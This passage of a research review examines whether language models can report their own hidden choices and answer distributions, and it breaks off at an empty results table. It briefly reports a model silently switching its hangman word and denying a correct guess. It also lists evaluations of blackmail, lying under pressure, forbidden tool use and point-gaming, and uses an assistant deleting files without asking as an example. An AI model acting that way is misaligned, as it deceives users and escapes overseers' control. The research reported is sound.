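Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that some such record is necessary. In hangman, the host picks a secret word, shows a blank for each letter and fills in the letters that the player guesses. Suppose "lamp" and "desk" both still fit the four blanks, and the player guesses A. The host must say yes if the word is "lamp" and no if it is "desk". A model that has only the public conversation gets the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each and can't be reliably right in both. It could avoid this by making the word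 clear from the conversation, but that would spoil the game.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested four open models from 2025. After four turns they split each game into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fitted the board, including the one revealed. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and denied the other four. They played 50 games with each combination of model and set-up:

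| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Also its reasoning from earlier turns | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Also private notes, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The questions about other candidates matter because copies can agree on a word without having chosen it. GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" more often than any other word, so a tester who only regenerated the reveal might have thought the word was fixed. But without a private record, the same model often confirmed several different words. Four commercial and research memory systems didn't help, scoring between 0 and 14 percent, because they retrieve what the conversation contains and the secret word isn't in it.

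The study included a more practical case, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. With only the public conversation, the models passed in 2 to 26 percent of sessions, so a student could spend a session trying to diagnose an illness that the model had never chosen. With private notes, GPT-OSS 120B passed in 96 percent of sessions, but Qwen3 32B passed in only 18 percent, largely because it tended to reveal the illness.

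A model that reasons before it answers may choose a word and then lose it. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played hangman with Gemini 3 in its ordinary chat interface, which shows a summary of the model's reasoning. In the first turn, the reasoning settled on "GALAXY". When the player then guessed A, the model said the word had no A, because its reasoning had now settled on "JUNGLE". GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played without a stored word. All three models admitted this when the player asked them to be honest, but that question invited the admission, so their answers are poor evidence that a model can tell whether it has made a choice.

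Companies have since changed what some models keep. According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops its reasoning from earlier turns, while Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models keep it by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, describes reasoning as discarded between turns, but OpenAI also documents a setting that keeps it on supported models. A current model can therefore have a word in mind, in that it can choose one in its reasoning and still have access to it on later turns, which the Gemini of November 2025 could not do. But Anthropic's models may skip reasoning on simple requests, and a model that does so still hasn't chosen a word when it says "I've thought of a word."

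A tester checking such a model has to give the copies its private reasoning as well as the visible conversation. Copies given only the visible part would name different words even if the original run had written one down in its reasoning, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't chosen one. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API receive the reasoning in encrypted form, so they can't read it, but they can send it back with each copy's question.

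Reasoning can also make a late choice look like an early one. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, the user asks the model to think of four numbers, then to repeat, shuffle and discard them in its head. The steps guarantee that the last number left equals one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning first, gave matching numbers in 4 of 150 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150. But R1 could have waited until the final question to pick its four numbers and work through the steps. Its answers would match either way, and only other runs from an earlier point could show whether it had chosen any numbers at the start.

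For a question of fact, a researcher can at least argue that a count of answers reflects a credence, but here the count means something different. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 60 percent of trials, but this figure doesn't measure its confidence that it had picked 7, because it had not picked anything. The majority report "I was thinking of 7" would be false, and running a thousand more copies would only make it look better supported. The figure does describe the policy's bias towards 7, a bias that psychologists have also found in people. Comparing the copies shows that a single run had no hidden belief about the secret number, which a user who saw only one of the conversations would have had no reason to suspect.

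## Describing one's own range of answers, with samples and without

A single run of a model might be able to describe how the model's answers to an ordinary question would vary, because the policy already fixes that range. By contrast, a model that has not picked a number has no pick to report. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can describe their own range of answers. The paper is a revised version of *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, and most of its authors work at Apple.

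One of their questions was which A-road passes through Preston and Harrogate, in northern England. Of ten answers sampled from Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, seven were the A65 and three were the correct answer, the A59. The researchers also asked the model to reason about all the possible answers and then summarise them. It replied that no single A-road passes through both places, an answer that appeared in none of the ten samples.

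### Guessing a hidden word

To compare thousands of such summaries, the researchers needed a way to measure the distance between a short text and a set of answers. They proceed as follows:

1. They draw 50 answers to a question from the model at temperature 1.
2. The model writes a summary of its possible answers, with or without seeing samples.
3. They draw a fresh answer from the model and hide one word in it.
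4. A second model, the judge, reads the 50 answers and gives a probability to each word that might fill the gap.
5. The judge does the same again with the summary in place of the 50 answers.
6. They measure how far apart the judge's two guesses are, repeat this for every word except very common ones in 50 fresh answers, and take the average.

Their illustration is a question about Australia's first prime minister, with a gap after the name "Edmund". From the samples, the judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.78 and "Deakin" 0.18. From a summary that puts Barton at 70 percent and names two alternatives, it gives 0.70 and 0.28. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one guess into the other, here about 0.1. (Deakin's first name was really Alfred, but a faithful summary has to include the model's mistakes.)

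An ideal summary makes the two guesses equal. Let A be the sampled answers, S the summary and B a fresh answer. Kirchhof and colleagues call a summary ideal if

I(A; B) = I(S; B),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary written from the samples can't contain more information about the next answer than the samples do. If it contains just as much, a reader of either will expect the same next answer:

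p(B | A) = p(B | S).

The reader will then also make the same guess about any single hidden word, given the rest of the sentence. Conversely, if the guesses agree on every hidden word, they also agree on whole answers, as long as every sentence has a probability above zero. This is because changing one word at a time can turn any sentence into any other of the same length, and the guesses about single words determine how much each change raises or lowers the sentence's probability. The proof covers only summaries written from samples, but the same distance can also score a summary written without them.

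In practice the judge is an imperfect reader and no summary includes every detail, so real scores stay well above zero. The researchers give a small worked example in which a model answered seven times who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four answers named Röntgen, two named Lorentz and Zeeman, and one named Becquerel. The distances, in thousandths, were:

| Summary | Distance |
|---|---|
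| Röntgen | 102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly one of the others | 92 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly one of the others | 84 |
| The same, with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays added | 78 |

The score depends on which options a summary includes, which it ranks first and how much detail it gives. To check the measure, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write good summaries of sampled answers, then shorten them by leaving out some options or details. The full version scored higher in 93 percent of pairs. A summary with percentages scored higher than a bare list of the same options 80 percent of the time, so the measure is somewhat less sensitive to proportions. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a model has the proportions right, as a frequency report requires, than that it has named the right options.

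### Asking the model, and showing it samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, and four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The newest model dated from April 2025. They drew 1,000 factual questions from each of three collections, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

They compared four kinds of report. The first was simply the model's plain answer under greedy decoding, with no attempt to describe alternatives. For two others, they asked the model to summarise all the possible answers, either directly or after reasoning step by step. For the last, they gave the model ten of its own sampled answers and asked it to summarise those. These are some of the average distances, where lower is better:

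| Model | Questions where its answer never varied | Plain answer | Asked for all options | With step-by-step reasoning | After reading ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

Asking Qwen2.5 72B for its range of answers produced a slightly worse description of that range than its plain answer did, and step-by-step reasoning made the description worse still. The four Gemma models lost 11 to 20 points when asked for their range. The only gains from asking were a point or two, in a few small models. Reading ten samples improved on the plain answer by 3 to 7 points in 14 of the 16 models, all but the smallest Qwen and the smallest Gemma.

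The reasoning models did no better without samples. Qwen3 32B scored 93 with a plain answer, 96 when it reasoned about the possibilities and 86 after reading ten samples (lower is better). Qwen3 8B scored 103, 104 and 90. The other two, QwQ 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the plain answer by 9 and 12 points, but this is weak evidence about self-description. The researchers couldn't switch off these two models' reasoning to sample quick answers from them, so they sampled Qwen2.5 32B Instruct instead, which meant that both models were describing a related model's answers.

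The drop from 91 to 85 is only about 7 percent on the raw scale, but this understates it because nobody can write a summary that scores zero. People who read Qwen2.5 72B's samples and summarised them by hand scored 90 on a set of questions where the model, reading samples, scored 88. More samples didn't improve the model's score on TriviaQA, which was 84 with ten samples and 82 with either 40 or 100. The model's summaries of its samples are therefore close to the best this method can achieve.

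Reading samples helps modestly on average, but it helps more on questions where the model's answers vary, which are the ones where a user most needs the help. If a model always gives the same answer, that answer is already an excellent summary, and samples add little. On TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5 72B never varied on 85 percent of questions, reading ten samples gained 3 points. On SimpleQA, where it never varied on only 18 percent, the gain was 8 points. Some of the gain may come from details such as dates rather than from alternative answers, since the measure counts both. Extra length doesn't explain the gain, because summaries based on samples averaged 178 characters, while those based on step-by-step reasoning averaged 248.

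For short factual answers, that benefit took little extra computing. Averaged over the 16 models, a plain answer took about 1.6 seconds of computing and a summary of ten samples took about 3.7. The increase would be proportionally far larger for an agent cleaning out a folder if it had to run the whole task ten times instead of once.

It is unsurprising that samples help, because the ten answers come from the same policy as the 50 used for comparison. Anyone who reads the ten learns what the policy tends to produce. A person could do it, as the handwritten summaries show, and so could an unrelated model. The method's success is therefore evidence that models can summarize answers they are shown, but it leaves open whether they have any privileged access to their own tendencies. The more informative finding is that they described those tendencies so badly without samples.

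The summaries also don't fully report how often each answer occurs. Qwen2.5 72B typically wrote that one answer was "most likely" and that it "could also be" another, as the prompts suggested. From this, a user can learn that alternatives exist, but not whether they turn up in four runs out of ten or one. When the researchers needed exact proportions for other tests, they had Gemini group the answers by meaning and then counted the groups with ordinary code, because that was more accurate than asking a model to count. A developer who wants to report a figure like "seven in ten" can do the same.

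### Invented options and missing ones

To find out what goes wrong without samples, Kirchhof and colleagues took 500 questions from each collection and compared the step-by-step summaries of Qwen2.5 72B with its sampled answers. Gemini classified the summaries and the sets of samples according to whether they contained one answer or several, ignoring an occasional stray sample:

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
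|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

On 36 percent of questions, the model listed options that it almost never gives. For example, when asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, it answered 1988 in all ten of the samples shown. Its summary gave 1988 as most likely but added that the exhibition might have been as early as 1986.

The plain answer has the opposite fault. It hides a real alternative on the 46 percent of questions where samples differed (the 7 and 39 percent in the bottom row). A user who asked once about the road through Preston and Harrogate would probably have got "the A65", with no sign that three runs in ten would have produced a different road.

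Even when a summary and the samples both contain several answers, the two sets may differ. When asked for the founding date of a town in Colombia, the model suggested two dates in 1679. The ten samples shown for that question gave ten different dates, none in 1679.

The researchers conclude that the model hedges almost independently of whether its answers vary, though their figures leave room for a weak connection. The model offered several options on 67 percent of the questions where its samples agreed and on 85 percent of those where they differed. Some of that difference arises because the three collections of questions vary in difficulty. On SimpleQA, the hardest, the model hedged about 90 percent of the time in either case, while on TriviaQA it hedged on 58 percent of questions where the samples agreed and 81 percent where they differed. Hedging therefore gave some indication that the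 model's answers varied when questions were easy, but practically none when they were hard.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the failure. They asked for "all possible answers to this question", with an indication of which were more likely, rather than what the model itself would answer if asked 50 times. A model could reasonably read this as a question about the world and mention 1986 because some source might give that date, even if the model never would. Users who ask an assistant about its own behaviour want to know what it would actually do. But if the owner of the temp folder asked what the assistant might do with the files, it could mention moving them to an archive because that is a sensible option, even though it never does so, and leave out the deletions that occur in three runs of ten.

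### Reading samples to find out why they differ

The text of the ten folder runs could also help the user find out why the assistant asks in some and not in others. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), Nan, He and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and picked out the questions whose answers varied most. They then asked another model whether the disagreement came from an unclear question, missing knowledge, or both.

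When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen. Some of the answers mentioned that Borden served until July and others that Meighen took office in July, so the model had the facts and the question was ambiguous. A count of the answers alone would have suggested ignorance. In another case, a model was split five to five over the energy changes in a battery-powered torch. That question was clear, but half of the answers treated the battery as a store of electrical energy, when it stores chemical energy, so the model either lacked that fact or failed to apply it.

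A plausible diagnosis can still be wrong, because the reasons in a model's answers may not be what made the answers differ. Shkolnikov's models, for example, gave reasons for options that a random draw had selected. Nan and colleagues therefore tested the diagnoses by clarifying the questions and drawing ten new answers. Disagreement fell sharply on questions that the reader had labelled ambiguous, but clarification made little difference where the reader had found missing knowledge. This is good evidence for the labels as a group, though any single label could be wrong.

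OpenAI's o1-mini made the diagnosis from answers given by Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. The prompt presented all ten answers as those of a fictional person named Tom, because earlier research suggested that models reason more reliably about other people's answers than about their own. Since o1-mini was describing other models' answers, it needed no self-knowledge. The same procedure would work for the folder example. If the three runs that deleted files took "clear it out" as permission and the other seven did not, the user could reword the request, and a tester could check with ten more runs whether the split disappears.

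### Training a model to do without samples

Developers could instead draw samples during training and teach the model to produce the report in one run. Kirchhof and colleagues describe an early attempt, SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024). Xu's team drew several answers from a model, had GPT-4 summarise how they differed, and trained the model to write such summaries. A language model graded the results. When Kirchhof's team tested the SaySelf grading prompt on pairs of good and slightly incomplete summaries, the grader rated the good one higher only 47 percent of the time, which is about chance. SaySelf's grades therefore can't establish how faithful its summaries were.

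The Apple team tried a similar approach with Qwen3 8B, using 10,000 summaries that the model had written after reading its own samples. After 20 passes through summaries of Natural Questions, its distance on those questions fell from 93 to 87. On new questions from the same collection it fell only from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it rose from 95 to 98. The best result on new questions was an improvement of 2 points after five passes, but TriviaQA got 1 point worse. Training the model to prefer summaries to plain answers didn't help. The model seems to have memorised particular summaries and picked up their style without learning to describe its own answers in general.

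A confidence figure is a simpler target than a summary of every option. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to give one, and registered the plan publicly before collecting results. Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model for each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were correct. This count set the confidence the model should learn to report, from 5 percent if none were correct to 95 percent if all ten were.

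The main score is the chance that the model reports higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The untrained model scored 0.554, because it reported near-maximum confidence on 98 percent of questions. Training lowered the score to 0.509 and the share of correct answers from 57.2 to 49.6 percent, and the registered plan required Cacioli to stop.

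The cause was a filter in the plan. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli had kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. That removed 893 questions, including nearly all those where it should have reported low confidence. Almost every remaining example had a high confidence target, so the model learned to report high confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the registered plan, and the score rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same confidence figures shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the figures and not from practice with the format. A simple calculation on the model's token probabilities scored 0.701. But the retrained model used only two confidence figures, 5 and 95 percent, and the answers it marked 95 percent were right 77 percent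 of the time. One reason is that the model had got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85 percent of the training questions, so it saw few examples of intermediate confidence. The result comes from one small model, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory.

Even a successful replication would not give users a frequency report. Cacioli's targets record how often the model was right, so computing them requires an answer key. Suppose a model answers "the A65" in all ten runs and the answer is wrong. Its target confidence would be 5 percent, whereas a frequency report would put "the A65" at ten in ten. The folder has no answer key, since the user wants to know what the assistant does, not whether it is correct. Training on the share of samples that agree would come closer to what the user wants.

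Another approach is to train a model to list several answers in a single run. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3 8B to do this for medical diagnosis, coding and questions with missing information. In one case the model proposed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On the diagnosis questions, one trained version found more correct conditions per list than three separate samples from a conventionally trained model, and used 677 tokens instead of 1,191. However, its top answer was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the conventionally trained model.

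These lists look like frequency reports, but the training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence in them. A model could earn full marks for listing bronchitis even if it would never give that diagnosis when asked for only one. Still, a small change to the scoring would make it apply to self-description. Puri and colleagues penalise each confidence figure q by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A developer could instead draw a fresh run of the same model and count the outcome as 1 if that run gives the listed answer. If it does so with probability p, the expected penalty is

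p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. For an assistant that asks permission with probability 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports that it always asks. The developer would not need an answer key, but the fresh runs would have to come from the current version of the model, because training can change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. In Cacioli's rescued model, the share of correct answers fell by 7.5 percentage points while the model was learning to report confidence.

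One could also leave the report unchanged and train the behaviour to match it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied models that receive probabilities in the prompt and have to produce answers in those proportions. Qwen2.5 1.5B could usually state the distribution correctly but not follow it. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, it gave heads a probability of 0.678. Changing the prompt or the decoder removed at most 19 percent of the error.

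Their training method draws a group of outputs and gives each one the reward

2 × (target share of this outcome − its share among the other outputs).

Suppose the prompt tells an assistant to ask permission in nine runs of ten, and in a group of ten runs it asks in seven and deletes in three. Each run in which it asked gets a reward of 2 × (0.9 − 0.67) = 0.47, because it also asked in six of the other nine. Each run in which it deleted gets 2 × (0.1 − 0.22) = −0.24, because it also deleted in two of the other nine. Training therefore makes asking more common until the proportions match the prompt. With this method, the probability of heads for the unfair coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is much closer to the target but still eight times as high.

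Arabi and colleagues took their targets from prompts and did not ask the model to describe its own habits. Their result still shows that stating a distribution and behaving according to it are different skills, which a developer may have to train separately. It also suggests that a claim like "I ask nine times in ten" could become true without the model having discovered anything about itself.

### What would show that samples are unnecessary

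Samples are unnecessary in the special case where a question has four numbered options and the answer is a single token, because anyone with access to the token probabilities can read off the chance of each option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for GPT-4o and three open models. They also asked each model to state its confidence in its answer, then gave it the same questions with the option of declining.

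Both the probabilities and the stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline. Raising an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B made the model decline less often, and lowering it made the model decline more often. The internal activity just before the answer also contained more information about confidence than either measure revealed. Cacioli found something similar in the smaller Gemma. Before any training, a probe of its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of up to 0.837, while its reported confidence scored 0.554.

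A single run can therefore contain information about uncertainty that the model's words don't convey, which gives some reason to think better training could teach the model to express it. But confidence in one of four options is much less information than a list of free-form answers with a proportion for each. An internal signal that the A65 is doubtful need not indicate that the alternative is the A59, or that the A59 comes up three times in ten.

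The claim that models need samples to describe their own range of answers would be false if one model could pass the following test. A tester chooses several hundred new questions and situations, some where the model's behaviour varies a lot and some where it hardly varies. The tester runs the model 200 times on each and hides the results. A fresh run then has to state what the model would answer or do, and how often. An estimate from ten runs typically misses a true rate of 0.7 by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 0.14. If the unaided reports came that close across the whole set, they would be about as accurate as estimates from ten samples each. The set needs to include many different rates because a model that always claimed to ask permission "about 70 percent of the time" would be right about the folder by luck.

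The tester would also have to watch for a model that samples its own answers within a single run. A reasoning model might draft several answers in its private reasoning and then report on the drafts. That would be a useful skill, but the drafts would be poor samples because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in view. The tester could limit the reasoning, or check whether the reports stay accurate when the reasoning contains no trial answers.

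One clear success would refute the general claim, but a failure is evidence only against the models, prompts and training methods tested. Kirchhof and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier on factual questions, and did not prompt them to predict their own answers. Their results give good reason to distrust an unaided report from one of those models. Before relying on a newer assistant's claim that it asks before deleting files, a developer could run it on a few dozen test folders to check whether it does.

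## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A developer who wants to know how often an assistant deletes files without asking could ask the assistant or have someone else read a batch of its transcripts. The assistant's own answer has special value only if the assistant has privileged access, a way of knowing its own states that gives it an advantage over an outsider with the same evidence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate the idea with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

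A model can instead infer its states from a record, as a run does when it reads ten of the assistant's transcripts and counts the deletions. This requires no privileged access, because anyone could read the same transcripts.

### How people know their own minds

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much privileged access people have to their own minds. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we find out about ourselves much as we find out about others, by noticing what we say and do. He thought we know more about ourselves mainly because we are always there to notice.

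The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory makes a similar claim about attitudes: people who have no firm attitude work out what attitude would explain their own behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people who accepted one dollar to praise a boring task later said they had enjoyed it more than people who accepted twenty. Bem played listeners a recording of a man praising the task, told them what he had earned, and asked how much he had enjoyed it. Their guesses followed the same pattern. If strangers can reproduce a man's report of his feelings from a description of what he did, he may have arrived at the report in the same way. The match doesn't prove this, since he and the listeners could have reached the same answer in different ways.

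In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) contrast two indirect accounts of self-knowledge with the older idea of an inner sense that scans the mind. Peter Carruthers holds that people attribute thoughts to themselves by the same kind of inference they use on others. Alex Byrne defends a "transparency" view, on which people work out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, if someone asks whether you think there is beer in the fridge, you think about what is in the fridge.

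A language model can follow the transparency method without any copies. Asked whether it believes the files in a temp folder are safe to delete, it can answer by assessing the files. But the method doesn't work for questions about frequency, such as how often the model asks permission before deleting. A run that considers whether to ask only produces one more decision. If the model asks in 70% of runs and deletes without asking in the other 30%, its runs would conclude "I ask" or "I delete" in those same proportions, and no single run would reveal the split.

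### Predicting oneself better than a rival can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) based an experiment on the definition of privileged access. They gave a model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked it to predict the second character of its response. To check the prediction, they ran the model on the sentence itself in a separate context. They also asked the model to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to make each prediction without writing out any reasoning.

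Without training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If those examples contained everything useful for predicting Llama, Llama should have had no advantage. On datasets left out of the training, Llama predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8 percent. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More examples would not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 percent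 after 10,000 examples.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour.

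One of their results is directly relevant to frequency reports. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" in 60 percent of runs, "bear" in 30 percent and "bat" in 10 percent. A perfect self-predictor would say that the second character of its answer is "a" 70 percent of the time. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no information about such proportions. But on a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points. The rival trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. The researchers found the effect across several properties in GPT-4o, but in Llama it was weaker on properties other than this one.

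One proposed explanation for how a model predicts its own behavior is that it simulates itself. On this account, it computes the word it would produce, then works out a property of that word, before it writes anything. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. The model produces such outputs over many steps, and it can't run through all those steps internally before writing its first token.

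The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to what developers want to know: whether Llama would change its answer after a user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5 percent accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5 percent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved, but each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

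### Predicting a decision before thinking it through

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict the outcome of their own reasoning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. The researchers let a model reason about each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options. Then they asked it ten times to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. For comparison, they also asked it to answer the dilemma immediately, and they call this its gut answer.

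They compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

where p is the distribution after reasoning and q is the prediction or the gut answer. Suppose a model chooses the first option 70 percent of the time after reasoning. A prediction of 80 percent gives a divergence of 0.03, and a gut answer of 95 percent gives 0.32. In GPT-5.2, the prediction was on average much closer than the gut answer to what the model decided after reasoning.

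An outsider might have predicted the decisions just as well, so the researchers also had models predict one another. Across the whole benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than Binder's because the other models had not first learned about the model they were predicting. Each model may have predicted itself better only because it alone had any relevant information.

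The models may also have improved on their gut answers without looking inward. When Qwen3 32B was asked for a prediction, it spread its attention over more of the dilemma, and copying this attention pattern into the run that produced its gut answer accounted for 23.9 percent of the change in its answer. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the model was considering the dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning. If so, it was using the transparency method, learning what it would decide by thinking about the dilemma.

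### Noticing an altered state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models notice when their internal state is altered. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern of numbers associated with bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

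At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, no released model claimed to detect one. The successful answers reported an injection before they mentioned the concept, so neither the model nor an outside reader could have inferred the injection from the conversation up to that point.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern representing that word to the model's earlier activations, the model more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, and a researcher could make the answer false by tampering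 with that state.

Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh's team added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when they were given a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated. The experiment didn't include Lindsey's Claude models, which may be better at telling them apart.

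Using 821 concepts, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*: models can detect that something is wrong but often make up what it is. At the most favourable point for detection, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent trials, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9 percent. Three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". At one setting where detection worked well, it also said in 29 percent of trials with an injection that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some of its detection was real.

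Singh and colleagues also require that, for introspection in a strong sense, the model represent its own state rather than merely react to it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold would not qualify. A developer might still find such a program useful if its output was accurate and came from a state that outsiders can't see. Whether a model needs samples depends more on whether it has privileged access than on how it gets that access.

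### When an outsider does as well

Some apparent successes at introspection need no access to a model's internal state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured how strongly their activations favoured the learned fact or the new claim. The models then had to predict how strong each belief was on a three-level scale. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", and none of the conversation. It scored 57 percent at predicting the strength of the learned belief, compared with 48 percent for Gemma 3 27B's predictions about itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that both the classifier and the model used a simple cue, such as how common the names are.

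Models can also appear to detect their own temperature setting. According to Aoki and colleagues, Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its temperature after writing a sentence. When Song and colleagues asked models for a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence, the models generally reported a high temperature after the crazy one and a low temperature after the factual one, whatever the real setting. Another model given the same prompt and sentence could predict the temperature just as well. Temperature helps determine the policy, so a model that can't detect its temperature lacks one of the facts it needs to work out its own range of answers.

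Similarity between models can mislead researchers too. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) compares models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. For instance, a model might answer that "The keys are here" is better English than "The keys is here", and also give the first sentence a higher probability. If the model's answers match another model's probabilities equally well, the agreement is not evidence of introspection.

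A model's answers could match its own probabilities best even without introspection, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether models' answers matched their own probabilities more closely than the similarity between models would predict. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they compared 21 models and attributed the matches to overall similarity. However, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out, they inferred a lack of introspection from null results, and a test can miss an ability that exists.

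### Nine tests of behaviour

The experiments so far mostly concern second characters, grammar and injected concepts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can describe the kinds of behaviour that developers worry about. They used nine evaluations, covering:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on knowledge questions
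- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- handing such customers to a human
- lying under pressure
- "agentic misalignment", meaning blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat.

The study had 12 model entries. Six were smaller models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often a model showed the tested behavior in each one. For example, in the test of whether models give in to users, each condition was a school or university subject. A model might abandon correct answers often in law but seldom in physics, and a good prediction would reflect that.

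They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none. A model that gave the same figure for every condition scored 0. These are the averages over all models and evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with real behaviour |
|---|---|
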